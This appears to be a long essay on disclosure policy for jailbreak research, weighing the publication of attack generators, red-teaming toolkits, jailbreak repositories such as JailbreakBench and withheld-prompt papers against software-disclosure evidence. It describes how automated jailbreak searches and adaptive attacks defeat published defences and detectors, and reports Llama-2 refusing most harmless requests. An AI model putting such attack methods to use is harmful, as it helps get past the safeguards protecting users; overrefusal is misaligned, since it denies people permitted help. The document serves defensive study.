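### Why code differs from its output

Kolter's remark explains most of the difference. Suppose a developer blocks each new string a week after its first use, and generating another takes a day of computing. An attacker with only the published string gets one week of access, while one with the generator gets seven days out of every eight for as long as the generator still works on that model.

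Generators lose value too, but only when a developer changes the model or its filters enough that the search fails or becomes too expensive to bother with. The attack's 2% success rate against Claude 2 suggests that this can happen quickly, but Zou and colleagues were cautious about reading that figure as progress. They had tuned their attack partly on Vicuna, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may have suited OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's. Claude's chat website also seemed to filter messages before they reached the model. By 2025, two of the six researchers were describing the existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and much less effective than they had hoped. Even so, two years is far longer than most published prompts last against a hosted model that its developer maintains.

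A generator is also harder to use than a finished prompt, which only needs copying. This program requires a suitable open-weight model, the hardware to run it, and some patience with tuning. Finding a single short string can take about a quarter of a million queries, which would be hard to miss on a hosted service. The computing requirement keeps out casual users but does little to expose serious attackers, who can run the search on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no developer is watching, and send only the promising results to the hosted one.

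An embargo on a prompt can end when the prompt stops working, but there is no equivalent point for a generator. The most a developer can do is run the program, train a model against its output, and check whether the search has become harder, which takes time. Microsoft's testers spent six weeks preparing test material and trying out successive candidates before releasing Phi-3, a family of fairly small models. A few days' notice is enough to block a list of strings but far too short for that kind of work, so a longer embargo would have mattered more for the code than for the examples.

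Security researchers had faced a similar choice earlier. In 2019 the security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, explained its practice in *Why we release our security research*. Endgame had released a program that altered malware until machine-learning detectors no longer recognised it. It aimed the program at an imitation of commercial detectors rather than a real product, and published the best defence it knew alongside it. The company's principles were to consult people with no stake in the release, give affected parties early notice and generous time, welcome public criticism, and presume good faith in other researchers' decisions.

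Zou and colleagues met some of these conditions. They gave notice, though not much, and explained their reasoning publicly. They could not publish a defence alongside the attack because nobody had a good one. They also targeted real products. Endgame's researchers had also argued that although governments could rebuild the full GPT-2 model, this was no reason to give it to every unskilled attacker on the internet. The same argument applies well to attack generators.

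Researchers can also limit a generator's release by giving the program to developers months before everyone else, or by releasing it only to approved applicants. Some papers include the code but not the prompts, which stops people who can only copy. Some research repositories store a generator's output but leave out the program, which stops people who could run a program but couldn't write one from generating new prompts.

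### The argument from adaptive testing

Defenders have a stronger reason to want generators than the general benefits of openness. Testing a defence on a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks, and real attackers change an attempt when it fails. A defence can block everything on the list and still fail against almost any adaptive attack, which is one the attacker redesigns to get past that defence.

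The best evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini had both worked on the 2023 generator. The team attacked 12 published defences, adapting its methods to each. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an email.

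Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of the new ones. A third went from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that Zou helped develop in 2024, failed every time. The best of four separate detectors missed 71% of the attacks. Publishing a defence can also help attackers. They beat one prompt-injection defence 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time once they had its paper and code.

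Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested the worst case. They assumed plenty of computing power and gave their automated search each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a commercial service often can't see. They say they were not measuring how hard any defence is to break. The figures aren't comparable across defences, because the team followed each original paper's own test. The 96% result shows that the original 2% was very weak evidence of security, but it does not mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 96% of the time.

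Two papers from 2026 also found gaps between fixed and adaptive tests, though smaller ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences against jailbreaks of agents, and a guard that had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had looked strong on fixed tests let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. The second result comes from a subset of 40 cases that were already vulnerable, because testing everything would have cost too much. Both papers also proposed their own defences, which gave the researchers a reason to look for failures in older ones. Even so, no study in this group found that fixed tests accurately measured how well a defence works.

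Nasr and colleagues think this justifies releasing generators. They recognise that attackers could misuse their algorithm, but argue that silence would be more dangerous because people would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. The part of their case about ineffective defences is convincing, since a company that wrongly believes a filter stops 98% of attacks will connect a model to things it shouldn't.

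The second half is harder to establish, because their own findings show how little a public generator achieves by itself. They complain that researchers who did test against automated attacks usually took an existing one, often the 2023 program, and ran it without adjusting it to the defence, which made it another fixed test. People broke the 12 defences by studying each one and choosing a suitable attack. Human attackers also did better than the software. The team ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

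Public code is only a starting point for good testing. It matters most to people outside the large companies. OpenAI or Google can write their own generators or receive one in confidence, but a university group with a new defence, or a bank about to launch a customer chatbot, depends on what others share. Gated access could work fairly well for the university group, but it would work badly for the bank, because thousands of similar organisations would have to apply and someone would have to judge every application.

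### The companies' toolkits

Large companies have mostly chosen to release attack generators. Microsoft, NVIDIA and others publish toolkits that combine many attacks, including the 2023 generator.

Microsoft's tool, PyRIT, is a set of interchangeable parts for sending attacks to a model, recording the answers and scoring them (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft's red team had used it in more than 100 operations before the paper appeared. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for practically any purpose. It includes nine published attack methods, some of them added through a partnership with Stanford University. It also includes jailbreak templates that enthusiasts first shared on a hobbyist website, used with the site owner's permission. The website has since gone offline, but the templates remain available in PyRIT, in a form that a program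 can send to a model by the hundred.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues say that the toolkit "lowers the barrier to entry" for attacks on AI systems, and they mean this as a benefit to security researchers. According to a disclaimer, people should use it ethically and legally and report what they find to developers, but the licence doesn't enforce this. A later Microsoft paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges that more powerful tools, including PyRIT, can do more good or more damage. Microsoft nevertheless released it, hoping that other organisations would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

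Microsoft's testers used PyRIT to attack candidate versions of Phi-3 across 15 categories of harm. The developers retrained the model on what the testers found, and the share of harmful answers fell in every category. This is good evidence that the toolkit helps developers who can retrain their model, but it doesn't show that the toolkit had to be public to help them, since Microsoft already had it.

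The early version of PyRIT looks only modestly effective as an attack tool. In another test, Microsoft's team set it against Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password over ten increasingly difficult levels. The team used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write the attacks and reported success on the first four levels. PyRIT would presumably get further with a better model, and users can switch models without waiting for Microsoft.

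NVIDIA's toolkit, garak, works more like a scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending messages and examining the replies. Garak sends up to thousands of prompts per test and reports which kinds of attack succeeded. Its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as the MIT licence. Its many tests include forum jailbreaks of the kind Shen and colleagues collected and ready-made output from the 2023 generator. It can also run that generator and a similar one to produce new attacks. Derczynski and colleagues want non-specialists in machine learning to be able to test a model quickly. They point out that most research code needs significant changes before it runs on anything but the original target, and garak removes that obstacle for everyone who downloads it.

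Two features of garak deserve more attention than the paper's ethics section gives them. The tool logs every successful prompt, and users can retrain its attack-writing component on that log. For a hosted model, the log is a current list of working attacks, the most sensitive thing a jailbreak collection can contain. Users can also choose to upload the weaknesses they find to the AI Vulnerability Database, an open archive run by volunteers and researchers. This helps others learn, but someone who uploads a working attack on a hosted model before telling its developer has practised full disclosure, perhaps unintentionally.

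That attack-writing component was weak in 2024. It was built on GPT-2, which was then five years old, and drew toxic replies from GPT-4 in 2.9% of cases and from GPT-3.5 in 1%. Cohere, another developer, blocked so many of its messages that the team couldn't finish the test. The component's training data was also out of date, because developers had used the same public data to make their models safer. Publishing attack data can help both attackers and defenders, and in this case it helped the defenders more.

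Promptfoo, a third open-source toolkit under the MIT licence, is for companies that build applications on other developers' models. The user describes the application, such as a travel agent's chatbot, and promptfoo generates attacks tailored to it. By default, part of this process runs on servers belonging to promptfoo's maker, so the maker can turn away a suspicious customer or switch off a feature, which the makers of PyRIT and garak cannot do. A competent programmer could still connect the public code to another model.

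Users can download the code for all three toolkits without proving who they are. The makers' stated limits are requests. Derczynski and colleagues, for example, say people should run garak only with proper authorisation.

### Metasploit and the evidence from software

Derczynski and colleagues defend their release by comparing garak with Metasploit, a free collection of working software exploits. Metasploit dates from 2003, and the security company Rapid7 now maintains it. Companies use it to check whether known flaws still let someone into their own computers, but criminals use it too. Most security professionals have come to accept it because they think defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Derczynski and colleagues likewise argue that garak may help malicious users at first, but that finding and reporting weaknesses tends to make systems safer. They add that the release of exploits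 has prompted research on fixes. They cite other work for these claims and do not test them.

Researchers have tested the claim that publicity speeds up repair for ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, to estimate how disclosure changed the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment. That chance rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also moved faster on more severe flaws and more slowly on flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed itself, so who publishes a flaw seems to matter. That fits the Reddit jailbreak that still worked on many models after seven months, since a forum post has less influence than CERT/CC.

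Publicity also speeds up attackers. Ransbotham and Mitra (2011), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, examined security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When finders disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks on it began to spread sooner and reached slightly more clients. But the total number of attacks was slightly lower, possibly because defenders also reacted sooner and made the flaw less rewarding to attack.

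Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records of the files downloaded on 11 million computers to look for flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone announced them. They found 18, which had been exploited for 312 days on average. After the announcements, the volume of attacks on these flaws grew by as much as 100,000 times. This weakens the defence that attackers already have the material, because some attackers had it for most of a year and publication still brought in many more.

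Those three studies concern announcements of flaws, which may or may not come with working code. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant to tools. It covers about 25,000 flaws published between mid-2016 and mid-2018 and models which ones attackers exploited within a year. They exploited fewer than 4%. With other factors held constant, flaws with an exploit in Metasploit or a similar framework had roughly seven times the odds of being attacked, and flaws with simpler public exploit code had more than four times the odds. These are correlations, and people tend to write exploits for the flaws that look most useful, which attackers also prefer. The code itself must therefore account for less than the whole difference, though it very likely accounts for some of it.

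On this evidence, publishing tends to make both attacks and patches arrive sooner. For ordinary software this is often still worthwhile, because the patch protects everyone who installs it. Each Metasploit exploit targets a particular flaw, and once a company has fixed that flaw, it can use the exploit to check the fix. But an attack generator isn't tied to a particular flaw, so its user can run it against the repaired model and may get a new jailbreak. In this respect it is more like a fuzzer than an exploit. A fuzzer feeds software large amounts of unusual input to find unknown faults. Fuzzers are also public and widely accepted, but programmers can usually fix the faults that fuzzers find individually and permanently.

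Another difference is who can fix what a tool finds. A company that finds a vulnerability with Metasploit can fix it by installing an update. A company that runs garak on an application built on someone else's model can add a filter, rewrite its instructions or switch models, which helps, but it can't repair the model. It has to report the finding to the developer and hope for a reply. The research on patching therefore applies best to toolkits that model developers use themselves, such as PyRIT during the work on Phi-3, and rather poorly to the larger number of downstream users.

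Someone with Metasploit also still has to reach a vulnerable machine that belongs to another person, whereas someone with a jailbreak generator usually has a legitimate account with the service under attack or a private copy of the model. Security companies count attacks on software flaws with sensors across the internet, but no comparable public count exists for jailbreaks. Nobody can yet repeat these four studies for PyRIT or garak, so the claim that such toolkits improve security overall remains a reasonable guess.

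### If models can write the generators

A newer argument is that withholding the code protects very little if an AI model can write an attack generator on request, which would make much of this dispute obsolete. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support in *Claudini*. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try to improve on existing attack generators by repeated experiment, and report that it produced new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

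The result is impressive and probably lowers the value of withholding code. Zou and colleagues had already called their techniques straightforward to implement, and a programming agent makes implementation easier still. Derczynski and colleagues noticed that research code rarely runs elsewhere without significant changes, and an agent removes that problem too.

But the agent in *Claudini* began with published implementations, including the 2023 program, and worked for people who knew how to set up the experiments and recognise a good result. This supports a narrower claim, that once several generators are public, withholding another of the same kind achieves little because an agent can reconstruct or surpass it. The claim does not extend to a generator built on a new idea. Nobody can now test whether an agent could have invented the 2023 method in early 2023, when most researchers were failing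 to.

Attackers also have to get an agent to cooperate. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse such requests and watch for accounts that keep making them. This is hard to do well because a criminal's request for an attack generator looks much like one from the university group or the bank's security staff. Open-weight programming models have no such supervision. The generator also needs computing power to run, whoever writes the code, so a person without suitable hardware gains less from an agent than from a finished prompt.

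The argument also weakens the case for releasing generators. If anyone can obtain one on request, defenders can too, so publishing another helps them less. A well-maintained toolkit would still save them time and let different groups compare results, unlike an improvised program. Releasing a generator that adds nothing new therefore does less harm and less good than it did in 2023, so the decision matters less.

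A written description of a new method, however, matters more when an agent can turn it into a working program. In describing their "zone of skill", Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that an insight without code mainly helps people just short of the researchers' own level, because others couldn't implement it. Such an agent extends the zone to people who understand the description only roughly. Researchers who publish a method in detail but withhold the code may be withholding the part that is now easiest to replace.

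## JailbreakBench and other research repositories

Publishing an attack generator and publishing the jailbreaks it produces are separate decisions, and many academics withheld the jailbreaks. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) objected that nobody could reproduce the results without them, and that websites where hobbyists had collected prompts were going offline. The twelve researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, built a public repository that anyone can add to.

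### What JailbreakBench stores

Each record in JailbreakBench contains one of 100 forbidden requests and its category, such as fraud or malware. It also contains the finished jailbreak prompt, the model's answer, a verdict on whether the answer was harmful, and the number of attempts the attack needed. Each set of records includes the attack's settings and overall success rate. The first sets covered two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama-2, and two hosted ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompts came from the 2023 generator, two later automated methods and a popular template from a hobbyist website.

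The stored answers look hardest to justify, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave later advised researchers to keep harmful answers confidential. The risk is limited, though, because the models stopped after 150 tokens, a little over a hundred words, which leaves little room for working instructions. The answers are also useful for research because success rates from different judges are hardly comparable, and anyone who has the answers can score them again. When Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with human experts on 300 examples, a simple text-matching rule agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the judge they chose, the open-weight model Llama-3-70B, agreed 91% of the time.

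The verdicts are more sensitive than they seem, because a reader can load the records for one attack on one model and pick out the prompts that worked with a few lines of code. A public leaderboard also ranks the attacks.

To submit a new attack, a researcher runs three lines of code that package the prompts, then uploads the resulting file through a public form on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Chao and colleagues suggest including prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2 to make attacks easier to compare, but they accept prompts for any model. They reserve the right to check manually for answers that the judge wrongly counted as harmful. This check protects the quality of the scores, but the process they describe does not include assessing how dangerous a prompt is or warning the model's developer.

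### The reply to hesitant colleagues

Before the first release, Chao and colleagues shared the prompts and results with "leading AI companies", though they don't name the companies or say how long they waited. They report that after the release, the success rate of the 2023 generator's strings on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. In their main results, the rate was 47% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, so presumably most of the fall was on GPT-3.5. It is unclear whether OpenAI acted on the private notice, the publication or something else, but if the notice was enough, this repair did not need a public repository.

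Chao and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had hesitated to publish jailbreaks for fear of misuse. They reply that the code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts, and that most of the information in the models' answers was available through search engines. They also expect their repository to make models safer, because developers can train models on the jailbreaks.

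The point about code holds only for people who can run an attack generator. The point about search engines applies to the 100 stored requests but not to the jailbreak prompts, some of which use templates that can be reused with other requests. That point was also a judgement about 2024 models and may not hold for more capable ones.

Only the point about training describes a benefit, and early use of the repository modestly supports it. Two months after the preliminary release, Chao and colleagues listed two papers that had used the stored jailbreaks, one that had used their instructions for the judge, and six that had used the list of requests. They also counted Google's Gemini 1.5 team among the early users. Two months is a short time, but most of these researchers used parts of JailbreakBench that contain no jailbreaks.

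### A registration form and a secret test

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, built the WildJailbreak collection mainly for training. Dziri (2024) explains in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* that the team extracted 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, then used a program to combine them into new attacks. The collection has 262,000 training examples.

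Ai2 requires users to complete a form before they can access some of this material. To get llama2-7b-WildJailbreak, a model Ai2 trained on the collection, users must share their contact details and accept the institute's guidelines, according to the *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak*. Access is then automatic. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) cover both its datasets and its models. They forbid fraud, malware and harassment but exempt scientific research. They also allow Ai2 to end a user's access, though it cannot take back a downloaded copy.

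This is much weaker than the usual gated access, because nobody approves the applicant. If the dataset has the same terms as the model, a criminal with a throwaway email address could get it within minutes. Registration may still deter people who are merely curious, and it gives Ai2 some record of who took a copy. A stricter gate around the data would have achieved little by itself, since Ai2 also released the code that combines the tactics.

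MLCommons, an industry association that develops shared benchmarks, keeps far more material private. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5, a draft of the association's jailbreak benchmark. The team tested 39 open-weight text models with and without jailbreaks. Under attack, the share of safe answers fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and 35 models received a lower safety grade.

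Goel and colleagues used attacks that were already public, but they refuse to identify the attacks or the papers they came from. They describe the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems. Their published results replace the names of models and tactics with numbers, and they plan to use a hidden set of prompts in version 1.0. They want to avoid giving attackers usable prompts and to stop developers from preparing for a known test. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* invites researchers to contribute new attacks to later versions, so they can help with testing without publishing their prompts.

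The secrecy makes the scores harder to trust. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics were very effective and one had almost no effect, so the result depends heavily on which tactics they chose. Outsiders cannot check that choice. They also cannot re-score the answers, which matters because the judge made many mistakes. MLCommons gives error rates of 17% for harmful answers that passed as safe and 30% for safe answers that failed.

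A later MLCommons paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), suggests a partial remedy. It classifies jailbreaks by how they work and proposes that testers sample from every branch of the classification. An auditor could then check that a test covers all the branches without seeing its prompts, although someone would still have to confirm that each prompt was classified correctly. MLCommons (2026) stressed that this was a method and not a new release of the benchmark.

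Other organisations publish only part of their collections. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, has just over 1,000 expert-written prompts, 500 of them public. Scale AI also scores models on private prompts so that developers cannot train on the whole test. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, its security team released a free scanner with 179 community tests and six from its own bug bounty programme. Business customers can get nearly 500 more tests, based on techniques that are not yet public. This gives customers early warning, but any of them could leak the techniques, so the arrangement's safety depends on how well Mozilla vets them.

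### How jailbreaks improve defences

A developer can use a collection of jailbreaks to train a model to refuse disguised requests, to train a separate classifier that recognises attacks, or to test a defence.

Ai2 did the first two. Dziri reports that training on WildJailbreak made models substantially safer than earlier public training data did, with minimal effect on their general abilities. This is Ai2's own assessment, and the announcement gives no success rates, but it supports the idea that varied training examples help. The tactics came from users' conversations, and a company with a popular chatbot already has millions of those, so small developers and universities gain much more from a shared collection.

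Ai2 trained its classifier, WildGuard, a fairly small model, on 87,000 labelled examples and tested it on 5,299 other human-labelled examples and ten public benchmarks. It scored up to 4.8% higher than GPT-4 on disguised harmful requests. Dziri also reports that it filtered prompts for other models better than rivals such as LlamaGuard2, both in stopping harmful prompts and in letting harmless ones through. These results are encouraging, but they come from fixed tests, which Nasr and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how detectors cope with adaptive attacks.

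JailbreakBench provides fuller figures, though its prompts were used to test these defences, not to train them. Chao and colleagues generated jailbreaks against undefended models, then replayed them against the same models with a defence in place. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded on Vicuna against four of the defences. One makes random changes to copies of the prompt, one rejects text that looks like gibberish, one deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains, and one swaps some words for synonyms.

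| Source of the prompts | No defence | Random changes | Gibberish filter | Deletion and checking | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 generator | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Attacks written by another model | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% | 22% |
| Website template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% | 17% |
| Template with automated search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% | 2% |

The gibberish filter shows the value of a varied collection. It worked very well on the 2023 generator's strings, which read like nonsense, but did almost nothing against the other three sources, so testing it on that generator alone would have overstated its effectiveness.

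JailbreakBench tests whether defences make models refuse harmless requests by pairing each forbidden request with a harmless one on the same topic. Without a defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests, and no defence raised that figure substantially. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them even without a defence. This caution may help explain why three of the four attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time on Llama-2. The fourth still succeeded 90% of the time. Chao and colleagues regard the refusal test as a quick check and recommend fuller tests of usefulness.

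All these prompts were new to the defences, but nobody had adapted them to any particular defence. Chao and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

On GPT-4, swapping in synonyms raised the success rate of the 2023 generator's strings from 4% to 15%. Perhaps OpenAI had trained the model to recognise the original wording, which the synonyms disguised. Shen and colleagues had seen the same effect with reworded forum prompts. Training on published jailbreaks can produce this kind of narrow protection, and the scores greatly overstate how useful it is.

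In *Fabien's Shortform*, Fabien noted that the requests used to train Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence, overlapped heavily with those in HarmBench, a public test set. After some informal experiments, he was still surprised by how well the defended model refused new kinds of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues, however, broke the defence every time. Together, these findings suggest that a defence can cope with unfamiliar requests and still fail against unfamiliar attacks. A test set that varies only the requests will miss this weakness.

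Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, someone who finds a jailbreak can send examples to the developer privately, and the developer does not need a public library to build the block. A larger collection would still help the developer check whether the block works on the rest of the class and whether it also stops harmless requests.

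### Ageing and training on the test

The jailbreak template that JailbreakBench took from a website succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular. Blocking every attempt that uses such a template is very weak evidence that a model can resist other attacks.

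JailbreakBench has a more basic problem, because its makers offer the same prompts as training data and as a test. Suppose a developer trains a model on all 100 prompts in a public set, and the model then blocks 98 of them but only 60 of 100 new ones. The public test would give an attack success rate of 2%, but an attacker with new prompts would succeed 40% of the time. Chao and colleagues tried to prevent a related kind of cheating by forbidding entrants to use the official judge while developing their attacks and defences, but they cannot stop anyone from training on published prompts.

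Private prompts make memorisation easier to detect. If a tester randomly divides prompts into a public and a private half, and a model does far better on the public half, its developer has probably trained it on that half. This could happen by accident, because developers collect enormous amounts of web data, which can include public repositories. Private prompts become less reliable as tests with use, since the developer of a hosted model can record every prompt that a tester sends.

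Public collections are also lopsided. Maple and colleagues warn that well-known styles of jailbreak dominate test sets, so developers may prepare for those and overestimate their safeguards. Most test sets also consist of single messages, whereas a real attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) finds that success rates for single messages and longer conversations differ by as much as 55 percentage points on the same model. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that standard tests are inadequate, but a gap this large would be hard to dismiss.

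Testing with old techniques can still distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk, such as biological weapons, a looser standard than requiring success across many areas. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

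This is the best sign so far that public knowledge of jailbreaks can help defenders, since two companies have evidently learned to stop published techniques. It is equally a sign that publication does not make a company act, because the developers of Grok and Gemini had access to the same techniques. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may well have undocumented weaknesses, and a model that fails the test leaves its users exposed to attackers using only published techniques.

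### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

In April 2025, Javier Rando, then at ETH Zurich, argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that most new attacks teach researchers very little. He complained that jailbreaking had become a contest for slightly higher success rates, like the long competition over ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In his view, a paper that finds a new kind of weakness is valuable, but one that exploits a known weakness a little better rarely is. Researchers already know that role-play can defeat a model's refusals, so another fictional scenario teaches them almost nothing. They also learn little from a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because they know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

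Rando cites the buffer overflow, a common memory fault in software. After an influential early paper explained how to exploit it, the work that mattered introduced fundamentally different exploits or defences, and security researchers did not write hundreds more papers about the same trick. He also says that people testing a new defence against jailbreaks still use the original 2023 generator and mostly ignore its slightly improved successors. He would still welcome papers that break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or that examine new kinds of systems, such as agents.

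The version on ICLR Blogposts, a site for posts accepted by a major machine-learning conference, includes objections from Rando's colleagues. Some argued that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would prefer newcomers to explore more promising problems. Others pointed out that systems are becoming more robust. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder to tell whether anyone has solved the scientific problem. He made a similar complaint with three colleagues, one of whom had helped build JailbreakBench, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They write that poor evaluations had often held back progress even on toy problems, and that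 language models have made the situation worse.

The MLCommons results suggest that a variant that teaches scientists nothing can still expose a serious vulnerability in one company's product, which that company would want to know about. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's safety score by more than 30 percentage points, and the models varied widely in which tactics affected them.

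But this is a reason to look for variants and report them, not to publish them. Incremental attacks are among the worst things to publish, because readers learn almost nothing new about how models fail, while an attacker gains a prompt that gets past the latest patch. A paper about a new kind of weakness may be more dangerous, but it at least gives defenders information they didn't have.

### What has to be public

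Much of JailbreakBench could be published without including any jailbreaks. The list of forbidden requests, their harmless counterparts, the judge and the scoring code let different teams measure attacks in the same way, and most of its early users wanted these parts. Publishing them helps attackers little, because attackers already know what they want to ask.

Only the few people who want to check a particular result need the prompts to reproduce it. Gated access could give them both the prompts and the stored answers. It would also let outside auditors examine the selection of tactics in the MLCommons benchmark without spoiling the test. However, someone has to manage access, and the obvious criterion, a position at a recognised university or company, would exclude many of the hobbyists who find jailbreaks.

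It is harder to decide whether to publish collections for training. Large companies could manage without them, but small developers need bulk data. Vetting every small developer would be as impractical as it is for attack generators, which is presumably why Ai2 made access automatic. Releasing a classifier such as WildGuard avoids part of the problem, because small developers can install it without seeing the attacks it was trained on. Attackers can also download the classifier and test attacks against it in private, but that takes more skill than copying a prompt.

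Public pressure on developers does not depend on publishing the prompts either. Customers can see from FAR.AI's results which models failed and how cheaply, and if a company disputes its score, FAR.AI could show it the evidence in confidence.

The strongest argument for full public release is that it helps people no gatekeeper would think to approve, such as a student with a new idea for a defence or an engineer at a small firm. Old prompts would usually be enough for them, so a repository could hold each new jailbreak privately and publish it once it no longer worked on any hosted model its maintainers could test. This would have made little difference to JailbreakBench in the case of the website template, which had already stopped working on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It would not protect downloaded copies of Llama-2, which remain vulnerable to one of the stored attacks.

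## Papers that publish the method and withhold the prompts

Many academics choose a middle ground between JailbreakBench's open library and the secrecy of the MLCommons benchmark. They explain how their attack works but withhold the prompts that succeeded, though some share them on request. This is meant to give other scientists the idea without giving novices a text to copy. How well it works depends on what else the researchers release, which varies considerably.

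### Four release decisions

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write jailbreaks automatically. The prompts raised the share of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 1.4% to 61% on Claude 2. The researchers told the developers before publishing. They described the method in general terms but withheld the prompts and the details of how they made them. One of the researchers, Javier Rando, later urged colleagues not to write most jailbreak papers.

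*Papillon* (2024) describes an attack generator of the same name that succeeded on about 80% of requests to GPT-4. The paper commits to publishing the whole program, along with the scripts that run its experiments. It withholds the successful prompts and any harmful answers, offering them only to "verified researchers" after a strict review.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways in which AI systems can act on material they should have checked first. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested four models for the paper. He published the test procedure, the scoring rules and edited prompts, but restricted the full transcripts to peer reviewers and the affected developers.

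In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), who also works alone, had one model try to jailbreak three leading models across 15 conversations. It succeeded in four of the conversations. He published nearly everything except the successful prompts.

| Paper | Published | Withheld | Who may have the rest | Developers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | General method, success rates, selected answers | Prompts and how the team made them | No procedure, though the team is open to working with safety researchers | Yes, before publication |
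| *Papillon* | Attack generator and experiment scripts | Successful prompts, harmful answers | Verified researchers, after review | Release statements do not mention it |
| Schwarz | Test procedure, edited prompts, scoring rules, summary results | Full transcripts, details of the riskiest triggers | Peer reviewers and affected developers | Yes |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Attacker model, code, logs, scores | Successful prompts, two of the five harmful tasks | Researchers who ask him | No |

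Only Shah and colleagues withheld the means of making more prompts. Papillon needs no existing jailbreak to start from, so anyone who runs the code can produce new prompts without seeing the withheld ones. The Papillon team recognises that malicious users could do this, so it provides usage guidelines and promises to monitor how people use the program.

Owiredu-Ashley's release has the same weakness. In his early experiments GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so he retrained an open-weight model until it stopped refusing, and he lists that model as part of the release. It is surely more useful to an attacker than the prompts from four successful conversations. Most casual users could not run it, though, because it is large and he ran it on four data-centre processors.

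Schwarz edited his material more carefully. Where a model had produced something close to working malicious code, he replaced the system calls, file paths and similar details with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. A competent programmer could fill in some of the gaps, but could probably have written the code without the model.

### Whether anyone told the developers

Owiredu-Ashley notified no developer because he had found no new technical vulnerability. The general approaches that worked were already in the research literature. Yet he withheld the exact wording because it might help attackers. These two decisions are hard to reconcile, because if a prompt is useful enough to an attacker to justify withholding it, the developer could use it too. Two of his four successes came in the first message to Claude Opus 4.6, and all three judges gave the answers the highest score for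 harmfulness. Anthropic certainly knew that such approaches existed, but may not have known that these versions worked.

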